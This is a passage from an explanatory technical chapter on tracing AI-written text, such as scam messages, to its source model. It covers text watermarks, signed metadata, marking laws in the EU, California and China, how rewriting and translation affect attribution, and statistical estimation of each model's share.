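Output fingerprints are accidental, so an investigator can do little when two models happen to write alike. A provider can avoid this problem by adding a tracer, called a watermark. In text, a watermark is a slight, secret bias in how the model chooses its words. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprints, which are checked by comparison with reference outputs, from watermarks, which are checked with a key.

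A watermark mainly helps with premise 2, that the profiles differ, because two companies that serve the same model with the same settings have identical output fingerprints but can use different keys. Premise 1, that the list of sources is complete, also matters less, because text written without the key looks the same to the detector whoever wrote it. Premise 3 becomes easier to defend because the key stays the same whatever the scammers ask for, although the strength of the signal varies with the request. A watermark does not help with premises 5 and 6, and editing can erase it, as it can blur a fingerprint.

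### The green-list method

Normally, the software around a language model draws each token, or word fragment, at random according to the model's probabilities. The green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023, changes the draw:

1. The software combines the last few tokens with a secret key to produce a number. The number looks random, but the same tokens and key always give the same one.
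2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example half and half.
3. It multiplies the probability of every green token by a constant greater than one, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.
4. It draws a token, then makes a new split for the next one.

Suppose the constant is 7.4. If the green tokens together had 50% of the probability, they now have 88%. But if a single red token had 99%, as "America" might after "the United States of", the green tokens rise only from 1% to 7%. The signal is therefore weaker where the wording is more predictable.

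The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't have the key uses green tokens only as often as chance would predict. The test statistic is

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

where *G* is the number of green tokens, *n* is the number of tokens in the text, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. If half the vocabulary is green and 130 of 200 tokens are green, then z = (130 − 100) / √50 = 4.2. An unmarked text would contain 130 or more green tokens only about once in 75,000 tries.

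Scam messages are often much shorter. At the same rate of 65%, a message of 40 tokens contains 26 green ones, and about one unmarked message in 25 would contain at least that many by chance. Ten such messages from one account contain 260 green tokens out of 400, which gives a *z* of 6. However, the messages have to differ. Scammers who work from a script repeat many sentences, and a repeated sentence produces the same green tokens every time, so the detector should count it only once.

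### Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text

The green-list method alters the model's probabilities, which can affect the quality of the writing. The *Gumbel-max* method leaves them unchanged on average. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first watermark with this property and reports that OpenAI implemented it internally.

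Here the key and the preceding tokens give every token *w* in the vocabulary its own number, U_w, between 0 and 1. If P_w is the probability that the model gives to the token, the software picks the token with the highest value of

U_w^(1/P_w)

Suppose the model gives "money" a probability of 0.7 and "funds" 0.3. If their numbers are 0.5 and 0.6, their values are 0.37 and 0.18, so the software writes "money". If the number for "funds" is 0.9 instead, its value rises to 0.70 and the software writes "funds". Over many contexts, the software writes "money" 70% of the time, as it would without a watermark.

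The detector looks up the number assigned to each token in the text. In unmarked text these numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. In marked text they tend to be higher, averaging 0.67 where the model chose between two equally likely tokens and 0.91 where it chose among ten. Over 200 tokens, an average of 0.60 would be nearly five standard errors above chance.

Google uses a third method, *SynthID-Text*, in its Gemini chatbot. The software draws candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them. In each round, it uses the key to score every candidate, and the higher-scoring one in each pair advances.

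Other companies have followed. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text through word choice (Bergmann, 2026, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*). Anthropic's watermark is based on SynthID and OpenAI's is called textGrain, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). OpenAI's detector recognises about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-alarm rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

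Those rates would be much better than the earlier classifier's for Models A and B. Suppose the 400 scam messages were emails of 200 tokens each, and Model A wrote 120 of them, all watermarked by its provider. The detector would flag 96 of those 120 and about three of the other 280.

| | Classifier | Watermark detector |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from Model A that it catches | 80% | 80% |
| Other messages that it wrongly flags | 30% | 1% |
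| Error in Model A's share | 5 points | 2.7 points |
| Probability that Model A wrote a flagged message | 53% | 97% |

The same correction as before gives Model A's share as (99/400 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 30%. The classifier's 30% false positive rate applies only to Model B's text and would be different for an unlisted Model C. The detector's 1% false positive rate should hold for any text written without the watermark key, so the investigator can estimate Model A's share without knowing what else is in the mixture.

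### Naming a provider, a model or an account

A positive test shows that a text carries the mark made with a particular key. How narrowly this identifies the source depends on who uses the key. If a provider uses one key for all its models, the test can identify the provider but not the model version. The provider needs a separate key for each version to identify the version, and one for each account to identify the customer.

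The key may also belong to a company other than the one the scammers dealt with. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow a service built on another company's model to rely on that company's watermark. A positive test would then identify the model's developer, but the service might hold the prompts and payment details.

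Providers keep their keys secret because anyone with a key could imitate the mark, so investigators have to use the provider's own detector. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lets companies restrict their text detectors to verified experts, including regulators, police, journalists and independent researchers. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says that researchers will get access to the company's detector first. Investigators currently have to try each company's detector in turn. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, companies that sign the Code have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a shared way of directing queries to the right detector.

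Checking a message against many detectors increases the risk of a false match. If ten independent detectors each have a 1% false-alarm rate, an unmarked message has a 9.6% chance of matching at least one of them. Among 400 unmarked messages, about 38 would be wrongly attributed to a provider. The simplest remedy is to divide the acceptable overall error rate by the number of detectors. To keep the overall rate within 1%, each of the ten detectors could raise a false alarm on at most one in a thousand unmarked messages.

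Account keys need a much stricter threshold. If a provider with a million keys counted 130 green tokens out of 200 as a match, it would find about 13 false matches for an unmarked text. To keep the chance of any false match below 1%, it would have to require at least 140 green tokens.

A provider could write an account number into the text instead of testing a million keys. Twenty binary digits are enough for a million accounts. The software could use the key to assign each position in the text to one of the digits, and favour green tokens there if the digit is 1 and red tokens if it is 0. In a text of 200 tokens, each digit would depend on about ten tokens. If 65% of tokens fall on the favoured list, a majority vote gets a given digit right about 83% of the time, but gets all twenty right only about 2% of the time. With 2,000 tokens, it gets all twenty right about 98% of the time. Error-correcting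 codes would reduce the length required, but a one-line text message would still be far too short.

Identifying accounts in this way may also conflict with European policy. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the marking duty concerns whether a text is AI-generated, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. Investigators will therefore usually need the provider's logs to find out which customer wrote the messages.

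### When only part of a text is marked

A scammer might insert a model's paragraphs into a human-written script, or a batch might contain both watermarked and unwatermarked messages. The investigator then wants to know how much of the text is watermarked. Li and colleagues prove that whether this share can be estimated depends on the kind of watermark.

With a green list, the expected fraction of green tokens is

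(1 − ε)γ + εμ

where ε is the marked share of the text and μ is the fraction of marked tokens that are green. The investigator knows γ. But μ depends on the probabilities that the model gave to each possible token, which depend on the prompt and cannot be recovered from the text. If half the vocabulary is green and 60% of the tokens are green, all of the following fit:

| Marked share of the text | Green tokens in the marked part | Green tokens overall |
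|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 60% |
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

A longer text would not help to choose between the rows, so the share is not identifiable. The count does give a minimum, since at least a fifth of the text would have to be marked even if every marked token were green. An investigator could also estimate μ by generating marked text from similar prompts, but the estimate's accuracy would depend on how closely those prompts match the scammers' own (premise 3).

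Li and colleagues show that the share of marked text is identifiable for watermarks whose test statistic is continuous, such as Gumbel-max. The main condition is that the model is never completely certain of the next token. The proof uses the lowest of the random numbers that the watermark assigns to tokens. In unmarked text, 10% of the tokens have numbers below 0.1, but almost none do in marked text, because a token with a low number is rarely chosen. So if only 6% of the numbers are below 0.1, about 60% of the text is unmarked and 40% is marked.

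Irreducibility holds here. The unmarked text is the known source, and its numbers are evenly spread no matter who wrote it, while the marked text almost never produces the lowest numbers. The largest share the unmarked text could have is therefore its true share.

A lower cut-off makes the estimate more accurate on average but more subject to chance. Suppose that 40% of a text is marked and that the model was always choosing between two equally likely tokens. With a cut-off of 0.1, the estimate is 36%, because a few marked tokens also have numbers below 0.1. A cut-off of 0.01 gives 39.6%, but only about 60 tokens in every 10,000 fall below it. Li and colleagues' best estimator avoids this compromise by using all the numbers. It uses a comparable public model to estimate what marked text looks like, then gives the most weight to the numbers that best separate marked from unmarked text.

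They tested it on passages of 500 tokens that three public models wrote as continuations of news-style and scientific texts. For each token, the software switched the watermark on or off at random, in known proportions. With Gumbel-max, the best estimator had these average errors:

| Text and setting | Average error in the marked share |
|---|---|
| News-style text, temperature 1 | 0.4 to 0.5 points |
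| Scientific text, temperature 1 | 1.1 to 1.7 points |
| News-style text, temperature 0.7 | 2.6 to 7.5 points |

The errors are larger at the lower temperature, where the models' output is more predictable and the watermark is weaker. An existing method, which labels each token as marked or unmarked and then counts the labels, was wrong by 8 to 28 points in the same tests.

The unmarked tokens in this experiment came from the same models with the watermark switched off, not from people. In theory this makes no difference, since neither kind of text depends on the key, but a test with human writing would be more convincing. The precision of the estimate depends heavily on the amount of text. With the 0.1 cut-off in the example above, 20,000 tokens (roughly what the 400 scam messages contain) would give a standard error of about 2 points. A single message of 50 tokens would give a standard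 error of about 35 points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

The estimated share is also only roughly the share of words that the model wrote. Each token's number depends on the few tokens before it, so changing one word can destroy the signal in several tokens.

An investigator with access to several providers' detectors could repeat the calculation with each provider's key. This would give a share for each provider that watermarks its text, and a remainder for people and unmarked models together.

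### Signed metadata

*Signed metadata* is a record attached to a file, unlike a watermark, which is part of the wording. The main standard is C2PA, named after the industry group that developed it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When an AI system produces an image, the provider's software writes a record of how the image was made, calculates a short code from the image's contents, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has changed the image or the record.

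A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark score. It involves no threshold or sampling error, and its certificate normally names the organisation that signed. The record can also include the model version and the time. But the record is easy to lose, because a screenshot does not copy it and many programs discard metadata when they save a file.

Most scam messages are plain text, which has nowhere to put a signed record of origin. For this reason, the European Commission's Code accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, while images, audio, video and text in document files must carry both a watermark and signed metadata. IPTC notes that the Code doesn't name C2PA, but that no other technology meets its description. An investigator should therefore look for signed metadata in the scammers' profile photographs and forged invoices, and ask for the original files instead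 of screenshots.

### What the law requires

The European Union, California and China all have laws that require companies to mark AI-generated content, but only the EU and China cover text.

| Law | What it requires | Must the mark name the provider? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video, and a way to detect it | No | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
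| California's AI Transparency Act | A hidden disclosure in images, audio and video, and a free detection tool | Yes, along with the system's name and version | 2 August 2026, after a 2025 amendment |
| China's labelling measures | Visible labels, including on text, and a hidden label in a file's metadata | Yes, by name or code | 1 September 2025 |

The EU's duty is the newest. An amendment to the AI Act gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Act does not prescribe a method, but the voluntary Code of Practice offers one. Companies that don't sign the Code still have to show that they comply in some other way. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral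 and OpenAI among the signatories. In September 2026 the list did not include xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

The Code encourages companies to put their name and the system's name in the metadata, and allows them to add the model's version number, but requires none of this. A European watermark may still reveal the provider. If only OpenAI's detector finds a watermark in a text, the text probably came from OpenAI. This inference fails if several companies share one watermark.

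California's law is more useful for attribution because it requires the provider's name, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. It doesn't cover text, so it would help trace a scammer's fake photograph but not the scammer's messages.

China's measures require the hidden label to include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may leave off the visible label at a user's request, but must then log who received the content and keep that log for at least six months. The log could be more useful to an investigator than the visible label, which scammers can delete before they send a message.

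### Text that carries no mark

The largest gap in coverage is models with public weights. All three watermarks are in the software that chooses each token, not in the weights, so someone who downloads the weights can run them with software that adds no watermark. The European Commission's guidelines apply the marking duty to complete open-source systems, such as chatbots, but only encourage developers of models released on their own to help with marking. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, told the Code's drafters that the requirements for open-weight models needed strengthening.

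Watermarking of commercial models also has gaps. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's watermark covers ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU, while API customers have to opt in. A scam bot would normally use the API, and its operator has no reason to opt in. A scam network in Cambodia that typed its requests into ChatGPT would not be covered either, because it is outside the EU.

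Even within the EU, much of the text in AI incidents is exempt. The Code requires a watermark on free-form text of more than 200 tokens but exempts very short text, and a typical scam message has about 50 tokens. The guidelines exempt translation and grammar correction, so a scammer could write a script in Khmer and have a model translate it into fluent French without any mark. They also exempt source code, messages between machines, and actions such as a web request. These exemptions suit the law's aim of helping people recognise artificial content, but they leave unmarked most of the evidence an investigator would have after an AI agent broke into a computer system.

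A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a provider's model did not write a message. Suppose a provider's detector, with a 1% false-alarm rate, flags 40 of the 400 messages. About four of those are likely to be false alarms, so the provider's models probably wrote at least 36. They could also have written any number of the other 360 through an API that adds no watermark.

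## Altered outputs and models missing from the list

Sulphate particles form in the air from gases and match no source's profile, so atmospheric scientists can tell that something changed after emission and report them separately. Text can also change between the model and the investigator, which would break premise 4. But rewritten text often takes on the profile of the person or program that rewrote it, which makes the change hard to notice. A model missing from the investigator's list (premise 1) can be just as hard to notice, because its messages may resemble a listed model's.

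### Editing, translation and compression

Skilled editors can hide a model's involvement. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study of about 6,500 texts in which experts' edits made machine-written text harder to detect, while text that a model had edited still did not pass as human. Editing for personal style removes less of the model's style. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), 81 people edited model-written text to sound more like themselves. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, their edits moved the text about half a standard deviation towards their own style, but it remained much closer to the model's writing than to their unaided writing. A scammer who tidies up a message may therefore leave much of the model's fingerprint in place, although the experiment did not test whether a classifier could still identify the model.

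Attribution is much harder when a model revises or continues a person's text. In *OpenTuringBench*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of seven open-weight models, or a person, wrote a news article. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.997 for unaltered articles, but 0.29 when a model had revised a person's article and 0.15 when a model had continued one. A newer method by Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, was only 42% accurate on these two kinds of mixed text.

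In machine translation, a second model produces every word of the translated text. As with paraphrases, a classifier trained on translated examples can still identify the original model. Modarres and colleagues found that when a model writes directly in Persian or Chinese, paraphrasing its text lowers attribution accuracy, as it does in English, but accuracy stays above chance.

Many messaging services also alter images in transit by shrinking and compressing them. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a classifier that identified which of 25 image generators had made a picture with 98.9% accuracy. When they filtered out the finer half of the detail, accuracy fell to 13.8%. A second classifier, trained on compressed, blurred and resized copies as well as clean images, was 83.3% accurate on the same filtered images. Its accuracy on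 clean images was less than one percentage point below the first classifier's. As with text, an investigator who can guess how an image was altered in transit can prepare for it.

### A draft by one model and a rewrite by another

In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a text still has the same author after it has been paraphrased. They collected texts by people and by six language models, and had four programs each paraphrase every text three times in a row. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.77 on the original texts. The table gives its scores after paraphrasing, counting the original author as the right answer.

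| Paraphraser | After one rewrite | After three rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Dipper | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Pegasus | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Most of the fall in the classifier's score came from the first rewrite. After ChatGPT's first rewrite, the score fell by 57% if the original writer still counted as the author, but by only about 7% if ChatGPT did. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise whoever chose the words, and in most of its errors on these texts it named ChatGPT. PaLM 2's rewrites had the same effect. Dipper and Pegasus, two specialised paraphrasing programs, were not among the classifier's possible answers, and errors on their rewrites were spread more evenly among the candidates.

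Altered outputs also affect estimates of shares. Suppose Model A drafted all 400 scam messages and Model B rewrote half of them. The two-model classifier from earlier, which labels 80% of A's messages and 30% of B's as "A", would label about 220 messages "A". The usual correction then gives each model a share of 50%. That correctly estimates each model's share of the final wording, but it understates Model A's share of the drafts, which is 100%.

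Which model is the source depends on why the investigator is asking. Tripto and colleagues argue that the original author should keep the credit for a paraphrased text where content matters most, as in plagiarism cases, but that heavy paraphrasing should change the author where style matters most, as in detecting AI text. For an incident, the answer depends on whether the content or the wording did the harm. Suppose Model A invented a fake investment scheme and Model B translated it into fluent French. If the scheme itself persuaded the victims, Model A's contribution did the harm. Model B's contribution mattered more if the natural French made victims trust the sender, or if the new wording got past a spam filter that had blocked the old one. An investigator should report the source of the draft and the source of the wording separately, since a single share cannot describe both.

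Researchers can already separate wording from content to some extent. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reduces a document to an outline of its claims, events and structure, then classifies the ideas as coming from a person or from AI. In a test on 50 stories that people wrote from AI-generated outlines, IdeaLens flagged 68% as having AI ideas, while Pangram 4, a commercial detector based on wording, flagged 8%. When a model wrote from a detailed human outline, IdeaLens flagged 7% of documents and Pangram flagged 92%.

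General-purpose models can now do this without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI ideas in 98% of the stories that people had written from AI plans. These tests separate AI ideas from human ones but do not identify which model produced the idea. IdeaLens was also trained on documents of at least 500 words, far longer than a typical scam message.

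Provider records may be a better way to find the first model. Somebody has to give Model B the draft it rewrites, so B's provider may have both versions in its logs. Other providers could then search their own logs for the draft.

### Imitating another model

Rewriting can also make a model look responsible for text it did not produce. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote summaries so that classifiers attributed 60.8% of them to a model chosen in advance (70.2% for news). The same classifiers were 85.9% accurate on unaltered summaries.

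Imitation is more dangerous than careless editing. Random changes weaken matches and scatter errors across several candidates, so an investigator may correctly conclude that the evidence is poor. But successful imitation produces a strong match to the wrong model. Suppose Model A wrote all 400 messages, but someone disguised them well enough that the two-model classifier labeled 61% of them "B". The correction would give Model B a share of 82%.

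A stylistic match is therefore weak evidence against a provider if someone had a reason to frame it or to hide the real source. The investigator should look for evidence that rewriting the output cannot change, such as the accused provider's logs or the credentials on a seized server.

### Models missing from the list

A *closed-set* classifier assigns every text to one of the listed models, even if none of them produced it. An *open-set* method can also return "none of these", usually when even the best match is poor. Researchers test open-set methods by leaving some models out of the training data and counting how often the method rejects their outputs.

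Livne and colleagues trained a classifier on 17 of 27 image generators and tested it on the other ten, repeating this with five random selections. They set the threshold so that the classifier accepted 95% of images from the 17 listed generators. Ko and colleagues took a similar approach to text. They adapted a separate version of a language model to the writing of each of three families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), then attributed each text to the family whose version gave it the highest probability relative to unrelated writing. They labeled a text "none" if the unadapted model gave it a higher probability than any of the three versions did.

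| Source missing from the list | Outputs rejected as "none of these" |
|---|---|
| **Images** | |
| Imagen 4 | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 96% |
| SDXL | 41% |
| Four fine-tunes of SDXL | 8% to 37% |
| Midjourney 6 | 3% |
| DALL·E 3 | 3% |
| **Text** | |
| Granite 3.0 | 75% |
| Falcon3 | 68% |
| Seven recent models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.4% or less |

Open-set methods work well when the missing model is unlike anything on the list. Fine-tunes and close relatives of listed models are harder, which may explain the classifier's failure on Midjourney 6, since Midjourney 7 was on the list. The classifier also assigned nearly all of DALL·E 3's images to a listed generator, a failure that family relationships do not explain.

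The text results are more worrying because the models that the method failed to reject include some that a scammer might well use. The method attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude and 91% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's to GPT. Distillation is one possible reason, since the method correctly identified the teacher family of all six models with a known teacher, even when their starting weights came from elsewhere. Ko and colleagues do not assume that the seven recent models had such teachers, but the resemblance would mislead an investigator whatever its cause.

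Asking a model which model wrote a text, without supplying any candidates, does not solve the problem. Desai and colleagues tested this by giving frontier models single stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for only 35.1% of those from the other eight. In effect, the models Fable 5.2 had learned about replaced the investigator's list.

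Fable 5.2 and two other frontier models attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. If Claude and Kimi K3 had each written 100 of the scam messages, and the same rates applied, about 190 would be attributed to Claude. The three models' explanations suggest two causes. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 share some of Claude's habits, such as dry wit. But in most other cases where the three models wrongly named Claude, their explanations cited few of its distinctive traits, so they had apparently defaulted to a familiar company.

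Comparing the two studies suggests that a better list would eliminate some of these errors. A method with only three model families on its list mistook Kimi K2.6 for Claude, but Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot as the developer for 77% of Kimi K2.6's texts. Those texts evidently have distinctive features that a method can use if it has information about them.

A missing version matters less if the investigator only needs to identify the family. Ko and colleagues trained their method on the oldest of four versions in each of five families and tested it on the three newer ones. Accuracy in naming the family fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and to 74.3% when the type of text also changed. Naming the exact version is harder. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and frontier models often named an older model from the same company.

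Once an investigator knows about a missing model, adding it can be quick. Livne and colleagues added ten image generators to an existing classifier in about two minutes by retraining only its last layer. The retrained classifier identified the new generators with 85% accuracy, while its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. They also grouped images from the missing generators without labels. Most groups came overwhelmingly from one generator, though images from closely related generators tended to fall into the same group. An investigator could use such a group to discover a model that nobody had thought to test.

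An investigator who suspects a single model can test whether that model or something else wrote the text, without using a list of candidates. Radvand and Duenyas (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, developed a statistical test for this and proved that its false positive and false negative rates both shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. The proof requires the other source to be distinguishable from the suspected model, so the test cannot rule out a near-copy of that model.

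### The "unknown" category in microbiology

Microbiologists face the same problem when they trace bacteria in a water sample to sewage, farm animals or soil. According to *Benchmarking MicrobIEM*, many of them use SourceTracker, a program Knights and colleagues published in 2011. The program estimates how much each known environment contributed to a sample and puts whatever matches none of them into an "unknown" category. *Polyphasic Analysis of a Middle Ages Coprolite Microbiota, Belgium* used it to compare a piece of medieval faeces with hundreds of samples from soil, human bodies and animal guts, without having to assume that one of them was the source.

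SourceTracker considers each DNA sequence in the sample separately. The probability that sequence *i* came from source *v* is proportional to

P(xᵢ | v) × P(v | the rest of the sample)

The first term is how common the sequence is in that source, and the second is the share of the rest of the sample that the program currently assigns to that source. The program reassigns the sequences one by one, many times over, and averages the results to get each source's share. For scam messages, the same calculation would combine how typical a message is of Model A with Model A's apparent share of the other messages.

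Leaving out the unknown category biases the results. *Microbial community dissimilarity for source tracking with application in forensic studies* describes a simple method that divides the whole sample among the listed sources, and notes that the method overestimates their shares if a true source is missing. Including the category only partly helps, because bacteria that live in both a listed and an unlisted environment can still be attributed to the listed one.

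A longer list of candidates can make the estimate of the unknown share less accurate. *STENSL* reports simulations in which the unknown source supplied between 0% and 90% of the sample. With six candidates, three of them real contributors, every method estimated the unknown share well. As the number of candidates grew, existing methods increasingly underestimated it, partly because they assigned some of the unknown material to candidates that had contributed nothing. An investigator who adds every available language model to the list could have the same problem. It is better to drop models that other evidence rules out, such as those released after the messages were sent.

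### Checking whether the listed models could have produced the batch

Scientists who trace river sediment to eroding soils often check that each measurement in the sediment falls within the range found in the possible sources. If it doesn't, either a source is missing or something changed the sediment on the way. An investigator can run the same check on the words in a model's output, but has to check the words together rather than one at a time.

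Suppose "kindly" appears in 80% of Model A's messages and 30% of Model B's, while "urgent" appears in 20% of A's and 70% of B's. In the 400 scam messages, "kindly" appears in 60% and "urgent" in 70%. Either figure is possible alone, but no mixture of A and B can produce both, because the first requires Model A to have written 60% of the messages and the second requires it to have written none.

The *residuals*, the differences between the observed figures and the best fit, measure the size of the conflict. The closest mixture is 30% A and 70% B, which predicts 45% for "kindly" and 55% for "urgent". Both are 15 percentage points too low. With 400 messages, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gaps. With 20 messages, the standard error would be about 11 points, and the investigator could easily miss the problem.

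If nobody altered the messages, models missing from the list must have written at least 30% of the batch. The two percentages add up to 100 in any mixture of A and B, but here they add up to 130. Even a model that used both words in every message would need to have written 30% of the batch to raise the total that far.

Now suppose each word appears in 50% of the messages. A mixture of 40% A and 60% B fits with no residuals. But an unlisted Model C that uses each word in 50% of its messages could have written the whole batch.

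Counting the messages that contain both words might expose Model C. If the two words occur independently within each model's messages, the mixture of A and B would put both words in 19% of messages, or about 76 of the 400. Model C alone would put both in 25%, or about 100 messages, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Each added feature is another way to detect an unlisted model, provided the investigator has measured that feature in the listed models' outputs. An unlisted model whose outputs closely resemble the mixture's would still go undetected.

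The same check detects some alterations and misses others. In the table, Model A drafted every message.

| What happened to the drafts | "Kindly" | "Urgent" | Best explanation using A and B | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 20% | All from A | No |
| Editors removed each word from half the messages containing it | 40% | 10% | None fits | Yes |
| Model B rewrote them all | 30% | 70% | All from B | No |
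| Somebody made 60% of them imitate Model B | 50% | 50% | 40% A, 60% B | No |
| An unlisted model that often uses both words rewrote them all | 60% | 70% | None fits | Yes |
| Model C rewrote them all | 50% | 50% | 40% A, 60% B | No |

Counting the messages that contain both words could expose Model C's rewrite, but not a good imitation of Model B, which would also reproduce B's combinations of words. A failed check doesn't show whether the scammers' prompts may have changed the models' habits, somebody may have edited the messages, or a model may be missing from the list. The investigator can test new releases and popular fine-tunes to look for a missing model, and compare the messages with any drafts found on a seized computer to look for alterations.

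An investigator can also measure in advance how often a missing model would go unnoticed. The investigator removes each known model from the list in turn, runs the analysis on that model's test messages, and counts how many the method wrongly assigns to the remaining models. If the method assigns most of Model B's messages to Model A when B is off the list, a good match to Model A does little to rule out an unlisted model that resembles Model A.

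## Estimating shares when some models leave more traces than others

Investigators can count only the outputs that reach them. Suppose Model A wrote 120 of the 400 scam messages in the sample and Model B wrote the other 280, but a phone network's spam filter let through only 20% of Model A's messages and 70% of Model B's. That means the scammers sent 600 messages from Model A and 400 from Model B, so Model A wrote 30% of the sample but 60% of the campaign. Premise 5 rules out this error by assuming that the sample is fair. Studies estimating AI's share of academic writing and studies tracing software flaws to particular AI tools both show how much unequal visibility can distort a result.

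### Human and AI text in peer reviews

Before a machine-learning conference accepts a paper, other researchers write reviews of it. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of this reviewing ChatGPT had written. They treated each conference's reviews as a mixture:

(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that a human reviewer writes sentence *x*, Q(x) is the probability that the AI does, and α is the AI's share of the sentences. This is the mass-balance equation with two sources. The team solved it in four steps:

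1. They took reviews from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as examples of human writing.
2. They gave a language model the papers and the reviewers' instructions, and used its reviews as examples of AI writing.
3. They measured how many sentences of each kind contained each adjective. From these frequencies they calculated P(x) and Q(x), using both the adjectives in a sentence and those missing from it.
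4. They chose the α that made the real reviews most probable, which is the value that maximises Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

If people use an adjective in 1% of sentences and ChatGPT uses it in 5%, a collection with the adjective in 1.4% of sentences is 10% AI text. The real method combines many adjectives, some of which had become far more common. A sentence in the 2024 reviews for ICLR, one of the conferences, was about 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as a sentence in earlier reviews.

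To test the method, the team mixed human and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true proportions for two conferences and within 2.4 points for a third. The best alternative method, which classified texts one at a time, had errors of up to 6.2 points on the first of these tests.

| Conference | Estimated AI share before ChatGPT | Estimated AI share after |
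|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | No data | 16.9% |

The true share before ChatGPT was presumably zero, so the middle column shows how large the method's false readings are. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant increase. Correcting a human review's spelling and grammar with ChatGPT barely raised the estimate, but text that a model had expanded from a person's outline counted almost fully as AI text. The method therefore measures how much of the wording came from a model, regardless of where the ideas came from.

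### One baseline or many

These estimates depend on knowing how people write without AI. If people in one field already used the adjective above in 1.4% of their sentences, the same calculation would give an estimate of 10% AI text even if there was none.

Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, measured this error in journal abstracts. They sorted articles into 234 groups by country or region (18) and field (13), and had GPT-4o mini rephrase up to 2,000 abstracts from 2020 in each group. They then estimated the AI share of articles from 2021, when the true share was still zero. They made one set of estimates with a single *baseline* (a profile of human writing and its AI-rephrased counterpart) for all the groups, and another with a separate baseline for each group.

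With the single baseline, the false reading averaged 4.4% but varied widely. It was about 9% for the United States and at most 1% for Russia. It was below 1% for mathematics and physics but reached 17% for economics and management, as high as any estimate for the conferences after ChatGPT. Most of this variation disappeared when Wu and Yao shuffled the articles among the groups at random, so chance does not explain it.

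Separate baselines cut the standard deviation between groups from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6. False readings still averaged 4–5%, because people also use some of the words that language models favour. An estimate of 5% is therefore little evidence that anyone in a group used AI.

The choice of baseline also changed the estimates for 2025, when many researchers did use AI. Compared with the average group, the single baseline overestimated AI use in the United States, the United Kingdom and other mainly English-speaking countries, and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil and Japan. The separate baselines gave much more even results for 2021, so they are the better guide to differences between groups, though Wu and Yao do not claim that they are free of bias.

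Liang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing reviews with earlier ones from the same or similar conferences. The equivalent for scam messages would be a collection from before late 2022, sorted by language and type of scam. Without it, an investigator might mistake human scammers' writing habits for Model A's.

### Splitting a collection by model

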